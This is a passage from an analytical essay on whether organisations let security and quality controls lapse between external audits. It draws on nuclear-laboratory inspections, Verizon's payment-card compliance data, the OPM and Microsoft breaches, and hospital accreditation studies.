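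Finally, auditors should record the number and age of exceptions alongside the pass rate. Under CMMC, an enduring exception can count as met if the contractor describes it in its security plan. If the organisation in the example had exceptions accepted for its 4 relapsed controls, its pass rate would be 95 per cent instead of 75 with no change in its security, but its number of exceptions would rise by 4.

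Exceptions have to be counted individually. Verizon reports only the share of organisations that use at least one compensating control, so its figure doesn't change when a company goes from one to ten. Verizon rightly adds that using these controls isn't bad in itself.

An exemption's age is harder to judge without an expected end date. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Planning* (2024) required sites to estimate how long each exemption would last and to enter approved exemptions in a central database. The 2026 order that replaced it still calls for sites to document and approve exemptions, but its exemptions clause does not mention an expected duration or the database.

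## What happened at nuclear sites that were inspected again and again?

Los Alamos went through eleven broad security reviews between fiscal years 2000 and 2008, four by the Energy Department's Office of Independent Oversight and seven by the local NNSA office. The missing-disk incident of 2004 and the breach of 2006 both happened during this period.

Much is public about Los Alamos and Livermore because Congress asked GAO to investigate after their security had failed. Sites that kept their controls working attracted less attention. The Energy Department also inspected all its weapons laboratories, so there is no uninspected laboratory to compare them with. These cases can show that inspections did not always prevent relapse, but not how much worse security would have been without inspections.

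### From missing disks to a shutdown, and back

In 1999 a scientist at Los Alamos copied classified information onto unmarked disks and removed them from authorised work areas. In 2000 two hard drives holding nuclear weapon design information went missing for a time. GAO reported that the laboratory could not account for other classified disks and drives on several occasions in 2003 and 2004. The shutdown that followed cost as much as $370 million and delayed important national security work.

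Los Alamos also changed management. The University of California had run the lab for half a century, but the Energy Department put the contract out to bid in 2005, and a consortium that included the university took over in June 2006. Police found the classified documents four months later, so the handover may have distracted managers and contributed to the decline that Aloise and colleagues described.

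NNSA's own security office, however, wrote in 2007 that the laboratory had responded to each incident with new policies and equipment, which had steadily improved security. It said incidents continued because nobody had dealt with their root causes. On this view, Los Alamos fixed each problem after an incident but left others in place, rather than slipping back. The laboratory's investigation of the 2006 breach partly supports this, because it attributed the breach to inconsistent use of a security management policy in force since at least 2001.

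The best evidence of real relapse is the laboratory's own 2007 plan to correct the causes of the breach. One of the seven critical problems it listed was that the laboratory had, in some cases, not effectively sustained its earlier corrective actions.

### Did incidents really fall?

By one measure, security improved sharply after 2005. Government Executive's *Los Alamos National Lab improves information security* gives the number of reported incidents each year that compromised or might have compromised classified information: 14 in 2003, 16 in 2004, 18 in 2005, 5 in 2006 and 4 in 2007.

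The last figure probably doesn't cover a full year. The five figures add up to 57, the total that GAO (2008) reported for 1 October 2002 to 30 June 2007. If the years are fiscal years, which start in October, the last one covers only nine months, and its 4 incidents are equivalent to about 5 a year. Incidents would then have fallen once, between 2005 and 2006, and stayed level afterwards.

The flash-drive breach came to light in October 2006, so on the same reading it belongs to the year with the fewest incidents. In the year with the most, staff were returning from the shutdown and may simply have been reporting more. Counting incidents also gives very different events the same weight. The flash-drive breach counts as one incident, as does a case in which the laboratory could not find nine disks and similar items after an office move. The Energy Department concluded that someone had probably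 destroyed them.

Part of the fall was probably real, because Los Alamos had much less removable media to lose. It had 87,000 tracked pieces in use in 2003 and about 4,300 by March 2008. The laboratory also destroyed nearly 30,000 classified weapon parts and cut its vault-type rooms from 142 to 111. Reductions like these are hard to undo by neglect, because they leave less to look after.

GAO's Gene Aloise thought the period was too short to tell whether the decline would last. In July 2007 the Energy Department fined the laboratory $3.3 million over the flash-drive breach. POGO's *Another Security Breach at Los Alamos* then reported another incident in the most serious category, in which someone had released classified data by email.

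### The same findings in different years

GAO did not publish the laboratory's ratings year by year, but it listed the fiscal years in which reviewers raised each concern.

| Concern | Local NNSA office | Independent Oversight | Position in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for classified documents | 2005, 2006 | 2007 | Tracked documents moved to a single library |
| Accounting for weapon parts | 2001 | 2003, 2007, 2008 | New inventory system in development |
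| Weapon parts in non-standard storage | Never | 2003, 2007, 2008 | 24 such areas still in use |
| Security of vault-type rooms | 2005 | 2007, 2008 | All faults remedied, according to the laboratory |
| Quality of self-assessments | 2003, 2005, 2006, 2007 | 2008 | Improving, but incomplete |

Concerns that drop out of this record and later return may have gone unexamined in between, rather than been fixed. Concern about accounting for weapon parts, for example, was reported in 2001 and 2003 and again in 2007, but Independent Oversight made no full assessment between those last two reports. It normally visited such sites every 18 months, yet its four full assessments of Los Alamos were in 2000, 2003, 2007 and 2008. It also made three narrower reviews in 2004, none of which focused on protecting classified material.

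The local office surveyed the laboratory in 2005 and 2006 without raising the issue of parts. It didn't raise it in 2007 either, when Independent Oversight did, so its earlier silence is weak evidence that anyone had fixed the problem. Comparing different auditors' reports can make a persistent weakness look like a relapse.

The two offices disagreed most clearly about non-standard storage, which the laboratory used for classified parts that would not fit in an approved container. Independent Oversight questioned the safeguards three times and doubted the laboratory's method of assessing the risk. The local office never raised a concern on its own. It had approved the laboratory's process for requesting such storage, which may have made it less inclined to question the results.

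Los Alamos between the 2004 shutdown and the discovery of the 2006 breach is better evidence of what can happen when independent inspections lapse than of what regular ones achieve. During that time, the more independent of the two inspectors never assessed the laboratory's security as a whole. The local office skipped its 2004 survey because of the shutdown. In October 2007 it had 13 security staff, and its officials estimated that they could cover only 15 per cent of the laboratory's facilities.

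Other findings recurred because the problems had not yet been fixed. Reviewers criticised the computer system for tracking plutonium and similar material in 2002, 2003, 2005, 2006 and 2007. The system was more than 20 years old and could not warn staff in time to stop a transfer that would put a facility over its limit for such material. In January 2008 the laboratory won approval for a $3 million upgrade; the 2004 shutdown may have cost more than 120 times as much.

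### How the laboratory closed its findings

Energy Department rules required the laboratory to determine the root cause of a finding, assess the risk, and compare the costs and benefits of the proposed remedy before closing the finding. These steps were meant to ensure that the remedy removed the underlying weakness.

In 2007 Independent Oversight found that some of the laboratory's plans had no risk assessment, and it doubted whether the actions in them would stop the problems from recurring. A year later it found that some of the root-cause analyses were too weak to identify what had gone wrong. GAO had made a similar complaint in 2003. The inspectors examined the repair process as well as the controls, as auditors worried about relapse should, but the process still had much the same fault five years after GAO's complaint.

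NNSA tried to improve matters by offering the contractor financial incentives, mostly for speed. For 2007 it offered more than $1 million for completing corrective actions on schedule, but the contractor missed the target. For 2008 it offered $100,000 for preparing plans on time and up to $357,000 for closing them quickly. As GAO describes them, none of these incentives depended on whether a repair still worked a year later.

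The laboratory traced 76 per cent of its past findings on information and computer security to inadequate policies, procedures or management controls. It responded largely by rewriting policies, a task that staff can finish by a deadline. But staff had already had five years to follow the old policy blamed for the 2006 breach.

The laboratory's treatment of vault-type rooms was more promising. Staff inspected every room, and an official told GAO that they had fixed all the deficiencies. The laboratory then planned to recertify each room every two years instead of every three, so someone would at least have gone back to check whether the repairs had lasted.

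### What was supposed to keep the improvements in place?

Laboratory officials gave GAO three reasons to expect that the gains would last this time, and GAO doubted all of them.

In July 2007, the Secretary of Energy issued a compliance order that exposed the laboratory's contractor to penalties of up to $100,000 per violation per day. The laboratory responded with a plan of 27 actions, which included reprimanding staff, recording that managers had spoken to employees about security, and revising the rules for escorting visitors into vault-type rooms. Most of the actions were one-time tasks. The threat of penalties would also end when the laboratory completed them in December 2008, just as it would need to start maintaining the improvements.

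Officials expected a new contractor assurance system to take over from the order. The laboratory would use it to measure its own performance and give managers early warning of trouble. Senior managers could already track whether the laboratory was meeting its milestones, but the measures that would show an everyday process breaking down did not yet exist. A federal official thought the full system might take another three to four years, and an internal assessment in September 2007 found gaps in how the laboratory's divisions were using it. So for some years after the order expired, the laboratory would have had neither the penalties nor a finished warning system.

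The last of the three supports was the contractor's annual fee, which GAO considered the most promising. Because the fee recurs, it can reward upkeep, unlike a one-off order. But less than 3 per cent of the $51.3 million available in performance fees for 2008 was tied to objective measures of physical security, and those measures mainly rewarded compliance.

NNSA objected that GAO gave the impression that nobody was dealing with the remaining problems. It pointed to reviews indicating that the laboratory's initiatives formed a framework for long-term improvement. Both sides were forecasting, because in mid-2008 the improvements were too new for anyone to know whether they would last.

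### The risk moves to the network

Los Alamos had eliminated most of its disks, partly by moving their contents onto its classified computer network. Officials acknowledged that this replaced a physical risk with a computer-security risk, but they expected to keep the network well protected. GAO's *Information Security* (2009) examined five important systems on that network, which served about 3,800 users.

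The laboratory had reviewed and reapproved all its classified systems in 2008 to satisfy the compliance order. GAO still found that staff did not always manage passwords securely and that users had more access than they needed for their work. Nobody had marked the classification level of individual documents on the network or kept an inventory of them, so the laboratory could not know whether people were opening files they were not authorized to see.

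The laboratory tested its controls every year, but GAO's own tests found numerous weaknesses that the annual tests had missed. Staff based the annual tests on each system's security plan, and the plans left out certain technical controls that had weaknesses. A system could therefore pass every year without anyone testing those controls.

The laboratory had found 104 weaknesses when it tested the five systems, but had not yet written plans to correct them. These weaknesses suggest that the repair was incomplete when the laboratory declared it finished. They are probably not relapses, since GAO did its work between November 2008 and July 2009, around the time the order expired.

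Yearly spending figures, which are rarely available, show how much the laboratory invested in upkeep. In constant 2009 dollars, its core security programme for the classified network cost $3.2 million in 2001 and $10.3 million in 2002. Spending on the programme then fell every year, to $3.5 million in 2006. Total spending on the network was slightly higher in 2006 than in 2002, so security's share fell from 16 per cent to 5 per cent.

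This looks like the pattern of fading fear, since spending jumped after the scares of 1999 and 2000 and then declined slowly until just before the next breach. The theory fits the middle years less well, because the missing disks and shutdown of 2004 should have led to another jump, but spending fell slightly in 2005. A laboratory official attributed the swings to the way funds were allocated, and some of the early money may have gone to one-time equipment purchases.

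GAO issued 14 recommendations in its public report and later verified that the laboratory and NNSA had carried out every one, which is some of the better evidence that outside auditors can get repairs made. GAO verified one of them, a plan for sustaining the improvements, in fiscal year 2012, but did not confirm the policies on marking and listing documents until fiscal year 2014, about five years after its audit. GAO's persistence probably helped, though NNSA and the laboratory had their own reasons to act. GAO verified each recommendation at only one point in time, so its checks don't show whether the repairs held afterwards.

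### Livermore passes, then fails

Livermore is a better test of relapse because inspectors recorded that its controls had worked. In 1999 Independent Oversight found significant weaknesses in the laboratory's ability to protect its weapons-grade material from terrorists. The laboratory corrected most of them by 2002 and appears to have kept its security at that level until 2006. Outside inspection may well have led to several years of better security.

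In 1999 the Energy Department judged Livermore poor at assessing its own vulnerabilities. The laboratory had corrected this by 2000, but in 2008 inspectors found the same capability deficient again. This meets the strict definition of a repeat finding. Aloise and colleagues reported it in a fuller review in 2009.

Livermore's guard force performed well in December 2006 but received the lowest rating in April 2008. The decline showed in force-on-force exercises, in which a mock terrorist group attacks the site and the guards try to stop it. The guards had to prevent any attackers who reached the nuclear material from carrying out their task. The laboratory's protection of classified material also received the lowest rating in 2008, and the inspectors recorded 54 deficiencies in all.

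Livermore's guards passed in 2006 and failed in 2008 against the same 2003 standard, so tougher attackers do not explain the difference. The Energy Department had raised its estimate of the terrorist threat in 2005, but it planned to remove the nuclear material from Livermore, so it let the laboratory keep to the easier 2003 standard.

The decline took at most 16 months. During that time the laboratory held no full test of its guard force and did not test equipment central to its defence, although the rules called for an exercise every year and smaller tests every quarter. Laboratory and NNSA officials agreed that the lack of testing had contributed significantly to the result. A key weapon system had developed technical problems so extensive that the laboratory's self-assessment should have revealed them.

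Other things changed in the same period. A new contractor replaced the University of California on 1 October 2007, as had happened at Los Alamos shortly before its breach came to light. That month NNSA decided to remove the most dangerous material and stopped planned security upgrades. People may take less care of defences that they expect to dismantle. The missed tests may therefore have resulted from declining attention to security, as well as being a cause of failure.

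The laboratory's self-assessments and the local NNSA office's surveys both missed the decline in the guards' performance. One Energy Department official called them "broken" because they had overlooked even simple failures to comply with the rules. An external audit added a great deal by catching the decline, but only after it had happened.

The laboratory recovered quickly, reporting by December 2008 that it had completed 74 per cent of the milestones in its plans to correct the physical security deficiencies. When Independent Oversight returned the following spring, the inspectors noted better physical security systems and "revitalized force-on-force testing", according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *U.S. Department of Energy review shows strengthened security posture at Lawrence Livermore* (2009). This is the laboratory's own press release about a preliminary report, so it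 deserves some caution. It also describes security only a year after the failure, when attention was still high, and Livermore had also looked good three years after its 1999 inspection, before that failure.

At the time, Congressman John Dingell summarized GAO's warning that security at the laboratories "appears cyclical", as quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *GAO says security threatened at national nuclear labs*. One full cycle at Livermore and a less clear one at Los Alamos are not enough to establish how long such a cycle lasts.

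The NRC stages mock attacks at commercial nuclear power plants, and the law requires one at each plant at least every three years. Because the NRC runs these exercises, a plant can't skip one without the regulator knowing. But Livermore's guards went from a good performance to the lowest rating in less than 18 months, so the exercises that plants run themselves between NRC exercises matter a great deal.

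### Y-12 and the contractor's word

In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the outside of the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department's inspector general found that staff had failed to maintain critical security equipment, including a camera that should have covered the area, and had relied too heavily on compensatory measures instead. Guards also responded poorly to the alarms.

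Federal overseers had accepted the contractor's own data about its security. Four years earlier, GAO had raised doubts about the assurance system at Los Alamos that pointed to this danger. NNSA replied then that such systems were still maturing at all its contractors, so the weakness was not limited to one laboratory. These systems can help managers catch problems early, but they are a poor substitute for inspection because the overseer learns only what the contractor has noticed and chosen to record.

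In such data, a broken camera can look acceptable if a patrol has replaced it. An inspector could have tested whether the patrol worked by setting off an alarm at the fence and timing how long a guard took to arrive.

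## Do computer-security controls stay in place between assessments?

The payment-card industry has kept statistics on lapsed controls for far longer than any nuclear site. Larger businesses that handle card data usually have an assessor check them against PCI DSS once a year. Verizon takes its figures from the interim assessments, before the companies have fixed whatever failed. Nearly all of these companies had passed a final assessment before, so interim failures give some idea of how many controls have slipped since then.

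Companies also have less reason to prepare for an interim assessment, because they can fix any problems it reveals before the result counts. According to Verizon's *2015 PCI Compliance Report* (2015), companies going through revalidation typically had their interim assessment about nine months after their last successful audit. Verizon's *2016 Payment Security Report* (2016) found that they then took an average of 90 days to fix the problems.

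### Twelve years of interim assessments

The table combines figures from several Verizon reports, most recently the *2024 Payment Security Report*. "Fully compliant" is the share of companies that passed every test at the interim stage, and the control gap is the share of controls that failed.

| Year of assessments | Fully compliant | Control gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.5% | 47.1% |
| 2013 | 11.1% | 14.4% |
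| 2014 | 20.0% | 6.4% |
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Some of these figures differ between editions. In 2016 Verizon put full compliance for 2015 at 37.1 per cent, 11 points below its current figure. eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) confirms that the 11.1 per cent figure is for 2013, although Verizon's *2019 Payment Security Report Executive Insights* (2019) dates it to 2012.

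Full compliance is a very strict measure because failing one test means failing the control it belongs to, the requirement that includes that control, and the whole assessment. Verizon's totals for 2022 and 2023 average about 448 tests per company. If companies had a 99.5 per cent chance of passing each test, independently of the others, only about 11 per cent would pass them all.

One measure can therefore improve while the other worsens. Between 2019 and 2023 the share of fully compliant companies fell by half, but the control gap shrank from 7.7 to 4.5 per cent. The average company failed fewer controls, even though more companies failed at least one. An attacker may need only one failed control, and a gap of 4.5 per cent still means about 20 per company.

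The most direct evidence of relapse comes from Verizon's data on companies that passed a final assessment and then had an interim one. Only 28.6 per cent were still fully compliant at the interim assessment, and the rest had at least one failure within a year of passing. Verizon later wrote that most organisations fall out of compliance within three to nine months.

Some of those failures may not be relapses. Assessors check a sample of sites, devices and systems, and Verizon acknowledges that a company can pass while an undetected fault remains. The interim assessor may have found a fault that the earlier one missed. The standard also changed several times during these years, so a company could fail a new requirement. Verizon thinks preparing for a new version of the standard took up time and attention in 2023 and probably contributed to that year's low figure.

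### What lapses, and what lasts

Requirement 11, which covers security testing, had the lowest rate of full compliance in every year from 2014 to 2023. It requires companies, for example, to scan their networks for weaknesses every three months and to hire or train someone to attempt a break-in at least once a year. The share of companies that met the whole requirement was 33 per cent in 2014, 51.9 per cent in 2019 (Verizon, *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure*, 2020), about 60 per cent in 2020 and 47.6 per cent in 2023.

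Testing probably lapses so often because someone has to keep doing it. A company that misses its spring scan can't make up for it by scanning twice in the summer. A company that has stopped testing its controls is also less likely to notice when they break.

Requirement 6, on keeping systems and software secure, is another persistent weakness. Only 52.4 per cent of companies met it in full in 2023. It also demands continual work, because staff must keep installing software updates. By contrast, 90.5 per cent met the requirement to encrypt card data sent over public networks. Once staff have set up that encryption, it can keep working with little daily effort, although the expired certificate at Equifax shows that equipment can still fail when nobody touches it.

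In 2023, 87.3 per cent of companies fully met the requirement to restrict access to people who need it for their work, but only 57.1 per cent fully met the requirement to identify users and check their identity. The latter requirement also covers revoking the access of people who leave and disabling inactive accounts, so companies may be better at deciding who should have access than at managing the accounts afterwards.

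Companies must keep an inventory of the equipment and software that the standard covers. In 2023, assessors found that 25.4 per cent of the controls for this very basic task were not in place, one of the worst results that year and up from 11.4 per cent a year earlier. A company is unlikely to update or test a server it doesn't know it owns.

In a 2018 survey of about 55 organisations, Verizon found that only 18 per cent measured their controls across their whole environment more often than PCI DSS requires. Rodolphe Simonetti, who ran the company's card-security practice, complained in its *Majority of Organizations Fail to Maintain Payment Card Security Standards* (2014) that many companies treated compliance as "a single annual event".

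### How far to trust the trend

Verizon sells assessments and advice on staying compliant, so it has a commercial interest in showing that companies struggle to do so. The early figures came from its own clients. It has since added results from other assessment firms, five in the 2024 report, but those firms sell similar services. Verizon says that it does not know what share of the world's assessments its data cover, and that "bias undoubtedly exists".

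A change in the mix of companies sampled can look like a change in security. Full compliance rose by 15.5 percentage points between 2019 and 2020, while the Asia-Pacific region's share of the data grew from 9.3 to 23 per cent. Companies there did far better than average, with 87 per cent fully compliant in 2019 and 85 in 2020. Verizon says the extra Asia-Pacific data probably explains the rise. If the region's share had stayed the same, the overall 2020 figure would have been about 36 per cent instead of 43.4, so the change in mix accounts for nearly half of the rise.

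The recent samples are also small. The percentages are consistent with 11 fully compliant companies out of 34 in 2022 and 9 out of 63 in 2023. Even if Verizon had picked the companies at random, the true share could plausibly have been 19 to 49 per cent in 2022 and 8 to 25 per cent in 2023. The drop between those years may have been much smaller than it looks, or mostly due to chance.

None of this casts much doubt on the main finding that, in most years, more than half of the companies had let at least one control lapse, even though nearly all had passed an audit and expected another. But every company in the data faces annual audits, so the figures can't show how much worse the controls would have been without them.

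### Was any breached company compliant?

Verizon also investigates thefts of card data. Verizon (2015) said that none of the breached companies it had studied was fully compliant at the time of the breach. Four years later, it said the same of breached companies that held a signed attestation of compliance.

Finding no compliant company among breach victims is strong evidence that compliance works only if many breaches were investigated, because most companies that had not been breached would have failed the same test. In 2012, 92.5 per cent of the companies that Verizon assessed were not fully compliant. Suppose that compliance had no effect on breaches and that 10 per cent of companies were compliant at any moment. An investigator who examined 20 breaches would still have about a 12 per cent chance of finding no compliant victim. With 100 breaches, the chance would be tiny.

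Hindsight further weakens the claim. Investigators already know that an attacker got in, and their job is to look for non-compliance, not to confirm compliance. They can usually find some fault, but it may have nothing to do with the theft. In 28.7 per cent of the investigations between 2016 and 2018, they could not identify a specific requirement whose failure had caused the breach.

Verizon has also argued that if a "compliant" company suffers a breach, specific controls must have failed. If any such failure counts as non-compliance, no breach could disprove the claim. Yet Verizon accepts that a control can comply with the standard and still be ineffective, such as antivirus software that misses a significant amount of malware. If an attacker got past such software, that would not show that the company had violated the standard.

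A 2015 comparison by Verizon is more useful. Verizon compared companies it had investigated after a breach with a control group of its ordinary assessment clients. On average, the share of companies meeting a requirement was 36 percentage points higher among the ordinary clients. For example, 71 per cent of the ordinary clients met the firewall requirement, against 27 per cent of the breached companies. The two groups showed no discernible difference on three requirements, including the physical protection of card data.

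Verizon expected the comparison to make the breached companies look better than they were, because its investigators made only a broad judgement on each requirement instead of running every test. But companies that hire Verizon to assess them may have more money or more experienced staff than companies that call it only after a theft. Either could reduce breaches even if the audits had no effect.

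Most of the breached companies had probably never passed an audit. Between 2010 and 2015, only about 9 per cent of the organisations in Verizon's investigations had validated their compliance before the breach. To estimate the effect of audits from that figure, we would need to know what share of similar companies that handled card data had validated. If 9 per cent had, audited companies were breached as often as the rest, but if half had, they were only about a tenth as likely to be breached.

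Even then, the companies would have chosen whether to seek an audit, and that choice can bias the comparison in either direction. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Sites that people had reason to distrust may have had more to gain from buying a seal, and the seal itself presumably didn't make them worse. Edelman studied privacy seals rather than security audits, but the same problem could affect any comparison of firms that volunteer for certification with firms that don't.

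### The Office of Personnel Management ignores its auditors

In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the federal government's personnel records, disclosed that intruders had stolen the files of about 4.2 million people. OPM later found that they had also taken records from background investigations, affecting 21.5 million people. OPM's inspector general, who is independent of the managers responsible for its computers, had audited the agency's information security every year.

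The inspector general's office told Congress that month that it had reported a serious weakness in OPM's security management as far back as fiscal year 2007. One of its findings, about system authorisations, fits the definition of relapse. Federal agencies must review the security of each computer system and formally authorise it to operate. The auditors had raised serious concerns about OPM's authorisations in earlier years, but dropped those concerns in 2012 after OPM improved. By 2014 the problem was back, and 11 of the 21 systems due for renewal were running without a valid authorisation.

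The auditors recommended that OPM consider shutting those systems down, but OPM kept them running because it needed them for its daily work. The yearly audit caught a relapse quickly enough to matter, though managers were unwilling to use the only remedy that would have had an immediate effect.

The auditors' other warnings were mostly about controls that had never worked. In 2014 none of OPM's 47 major applications required staff to log in with a government smart card, and OPM had no complete inventory of its servers, databases and network devices. The auditors had repeated findings every year, but that had not been enough to get them fixed. The intruders used a contractor's stolen login details, which would have been much less useful if OPM had also required a card.

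### The NSA's unfinished repairs

Edward Snowden had a system administrator's access when he copied classified documents from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. The NSA responded with Secure the Net, a programme of about 40 security measures. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general issued a classified audit of seven measures on privileged access, meaning the power to change systems or reach data that ordinary users can't. A redacted version became public in 2017.

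The NSA had at least partly carried out four of the seven measures. For example, it required two people to be present in data centres and machine rooms, but did not consistently secure the server racks inside them. It also introduced stronger login checks for system administrators, but did not extend them to every high-risk user. Someone who checked only whether the NSA had adopted these two measures could have marked both as done.

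The NSA had made less progress on the other three measures. It had not fully introduced technology to monitor what privileged users did, and it had not effectively reduced the number of those users or of the staff authorised to transfer data between systems. These controls are the most directly relevant to what Snowden did, and they were still incomplete three years after his leak.

As at Los Alamos, this was mainly a failure to finish repairs rather than a relapse. The audit is still good evidence that outsiders need to test promised controls, because these were left unfinished despite fear of another leak like Snowden's. It checked the measures only once, so it can't show whether those that worked in 2016 kept working.

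### The key Microsoft stopped replacing

In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including senior US officials. They had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. Anyone who holds such a key can forge tokens without knowing a password. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the hackers use it to access business and government email.

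Regularly replacing keys, known as rotation, limits how long a stolen key is useful. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated a breach at Microsoft, reported in 2024 that the company had rotated its consumer signing keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the manual process led to a major outage. Microsoft had not built an automatic process to replace the manual one, and it had no alert to warn staff that old keys were still active.

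Managers let a working control lapse because they wanted to avoid another outage. This resembles the pressure Rasmussen described. Each day without key rotation slightly reduced the risk of disruption, while the growing danger from an old key stayed invisible until someone used it.

Outside assessors were examining Microsoft during this period because it sold cloud services to the government under FedRAMP, which requires an independent assessment every year. Those assessments did not lead Microsoft to replace the key, perhaps because the system for consumer accounts was outside their required scope. Anyone who asked for a list of active keys and their ages would have seen the problem.

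The State Department, rather than Microsoft or an auditor, discovered the intrusion because it had paid for more detailed logs and its staff had written their own alert for unusual email access. The board recommended that cloud companies rotate keys automatically and that FedRAMP be able to order special reviews after serious incidents, instead of waiting for the next yearly assessment.

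## What do controlled studies in other inspected fields show?

The evidence from American weapons laboratories and the companies in Verizon's card data cannot show what would have happened without inspectors. Researchers who study hospitals, workplaces, air pollution and local government have had better data. Some could compare inspected organisations with similar uninspected ones, and others had monthly measurements between inspections.

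### One hospital, measured every month

Hospital accreditation is a voluntary audit against published standards. Joint Commission International (JCI), a non-profit accreditor, sends a team every three years to watch staff at work, interview them and read medical records.

*The impact of hospital accreditation on clinical documentation compliance* (Devkaran and O'Farrell, 2014) followed a private 150-bed hospital in Abu Dhabi from January 2009 to December 2012. Joint Commission International surveyed the hospital in December 2009 and did not check on it again during the next three years. Every month, physicians audited a random sample of patient records, about 12,000 in total, and scored the hospital on 23 measures, such as whether staff had assessed each new patient within 24 hours. These scores come close to measuring how fast controls decay after an external audit.

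Devkaran and O'Farrell used a method called interrupted time series. The researcher fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it. If the event made a difference, the second line may start above or below the point the first was heading for, or it may have a different slope. As an equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃s

Y is compliance in month t, D is 0 before the survey and 1 after it, and s is the number of months since the survey (0 before it). β₁ is the monthly trend before the survey, β₂ is the sudden change in level, and β₃ is the change in trend, so the trend after the survey is β₁ + β₃. The hospital serves as its own comparison because its pre-survey trend is used to estimate what would have happened without the survey.

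Devkaran and O'Farrell predicted that a hospital's compliance would go through four phases. In the initiation phase, the hospital adopts the standards and compliance rises gradually. It then climbs steeply in the three to six months before the survey, because staff know the date is near. After the survey it slumps as staff return to work they had put off. Finally, it stagnates, fluctuating around a level higher than where it began.

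The average of the 23 measures rose by 2.19 percentage points per month before the survey, dropped by 3.95 points immediately afterwards, and then levelled off about 20 points above where it had started.

β₃, which was −2.16, is the change in the monthly compliance trend after the survey. Adding it to the earlier trend of 2.19 gives 0.03 points a month, so compliance was flat after the survey. The paper at one point wrongly describes β₃ as the monthly fall in compliance after the survey. A fall of 2.16 points a month would have removed about 78 points in three years.

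### Decline, or just an end to improvement?

*The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* (Devkaran and O'Farrell, 2015) analysed 27 measures from the same hospital over the same four years. After the survey, performance fell significantly on 7 measures and rose on 2. The trend worsened on 13 measures and improved on 1. But three years later, compliance was still about 90 per cent, 20 points above its 2009 baseline.

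Most of the 13 measures behind the 48 per cent figure had levelled off rather than relapsed. Ten of them are percentages whose trends can be checked in the published figures. After the survey, those trends ranged from a fall of 0.26 points a month to a rise of 0.15, and six of the ten were still rising slightly. The largest fall was in the reassessment of patients' pain, which lost about nine points over three years.

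Compliance could hardly have kept rising at the old rate. In the 2014 analysis, it started at an average of 75.4 per cent, so a rise of 2.19 points a month would have taken it past 100 per cent by the month of the survey. Part of the 3.95-point drop is therefore measured from a level no hospital could reach. The problem is worse for some single measures. The trend line for completed anaesthesia and sedation consent forms reaches 115 per cent, and the "fall" of 15 points brings it back to 100. Devkaran and O'Farrell also describe an immediate drop in the monthly averages themselves, so there probably was a slump, but its size is uncertain.

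The rush before the survey was also less widespread than the 2015 paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, 74 per cent of measures were rising significantly beforehand, but the results section gives that figure for all rising measures and 48 per cent for those rising significantly.

The plateau after the survey is harder to reconcile with Rasmussen's theory, which would predict a slow decline that three years should have been long enough to show. A quick drop followed by a plateau is closer to what the compliance budget predicts, which is that staff give up the most tedious tasks as soon as the surveyors leave. Four of the seven measures that fell concern anaesthesia paperwork. Devkaran and O'Farrell thought staff had no incentive to keep up this paperwork with the next survey three years away.

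But the hospital's own physicians also audited records every month between surveys, which may have done as much to keep compliance steady as JCI's visit. Compliance might have fallen further at a hospital without those audits. Devkaran also worked in quality and patient safety for the group that ran the hospital, so it would help to have someone else replicate the result.

### Three surveys in eight years

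Devkaran, O'Farrell and colleagues (2019) followed a second Abu Dhabi hospital, a 650-bed public one, through accreditation surveys in 2008, 2011 and 2014 in *Impact of repeated hospital accreditation surveys on quality and reliability*. Average compliance on 27 measures was 89.2 per cent before the first survey, 95.2 per cent after it, 96.3 per cent after the second and 97.4 per cent after the third.

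The gains look small because compliance was already high, but the failure rate fell by about three-quarters, from 10.8 per cent to 2.6 per cent. More than half of that drop came with the first survey. Monthly scores also varied less after each survey.

After the first round, compliance mostly stopped rising before surveys and falling after them. The trend worsened significantly after the first survey but not after the other two. If compliance had slipped between surveys, staff would have had to raise it again before the next one, but Devkaran and colleagues saw no such rise. They concluded that a hospital that reaches high compliance will probably maintain it.

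This suggests that repeated audits may turn what staff do for the auditors into routine practice. But the study had no comparison hospital, and a large public hospital could have improved over eight years for other reasons.

### Hospitals with a comparison group

A much larger study, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (Gutiérrez, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), used records from Mexico's public general hospitals from 2000 to 2017. By 2017, 542 of the 962 hospitals were accredited. The researchers matched accredited hospitals with similar unaccredited ones and compared how the two groups changed. In a second analysis, they compared each hospital with its own past.

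Neither analysis showed a general improvement in quality. In the second, one measure of bloodstream infections improved, but deaths in health ministry hospitals rose by 1.28 per 1,000 discharges after accreditation. The matched comparison did not confirm this rise in overall deaths, although it found more deaths from diabetes when it included all public hospitals. The evidence that accreditation did harm is therefore weaker than the evidence that it did little good.

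Mexican hospitals needed accreditation to treat patients under a public insurance scheme and receive its money. The money went to state governments, which gave officials a reason to want hospitals certified regardless of conditions on the wards. Gutiérrez and colleagues cite interviews suggesting that some hospitals passed by sharing equipment or staff. If so, those hospitals met the requirements only during the assessment.

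Castro-Avila, Bloor and Thompson (2019) also used a comparison group in *The effect of external inspections on safety in acute hospitals*. They found that inspections in England did not reduce patients' falls or pressure ulcers.

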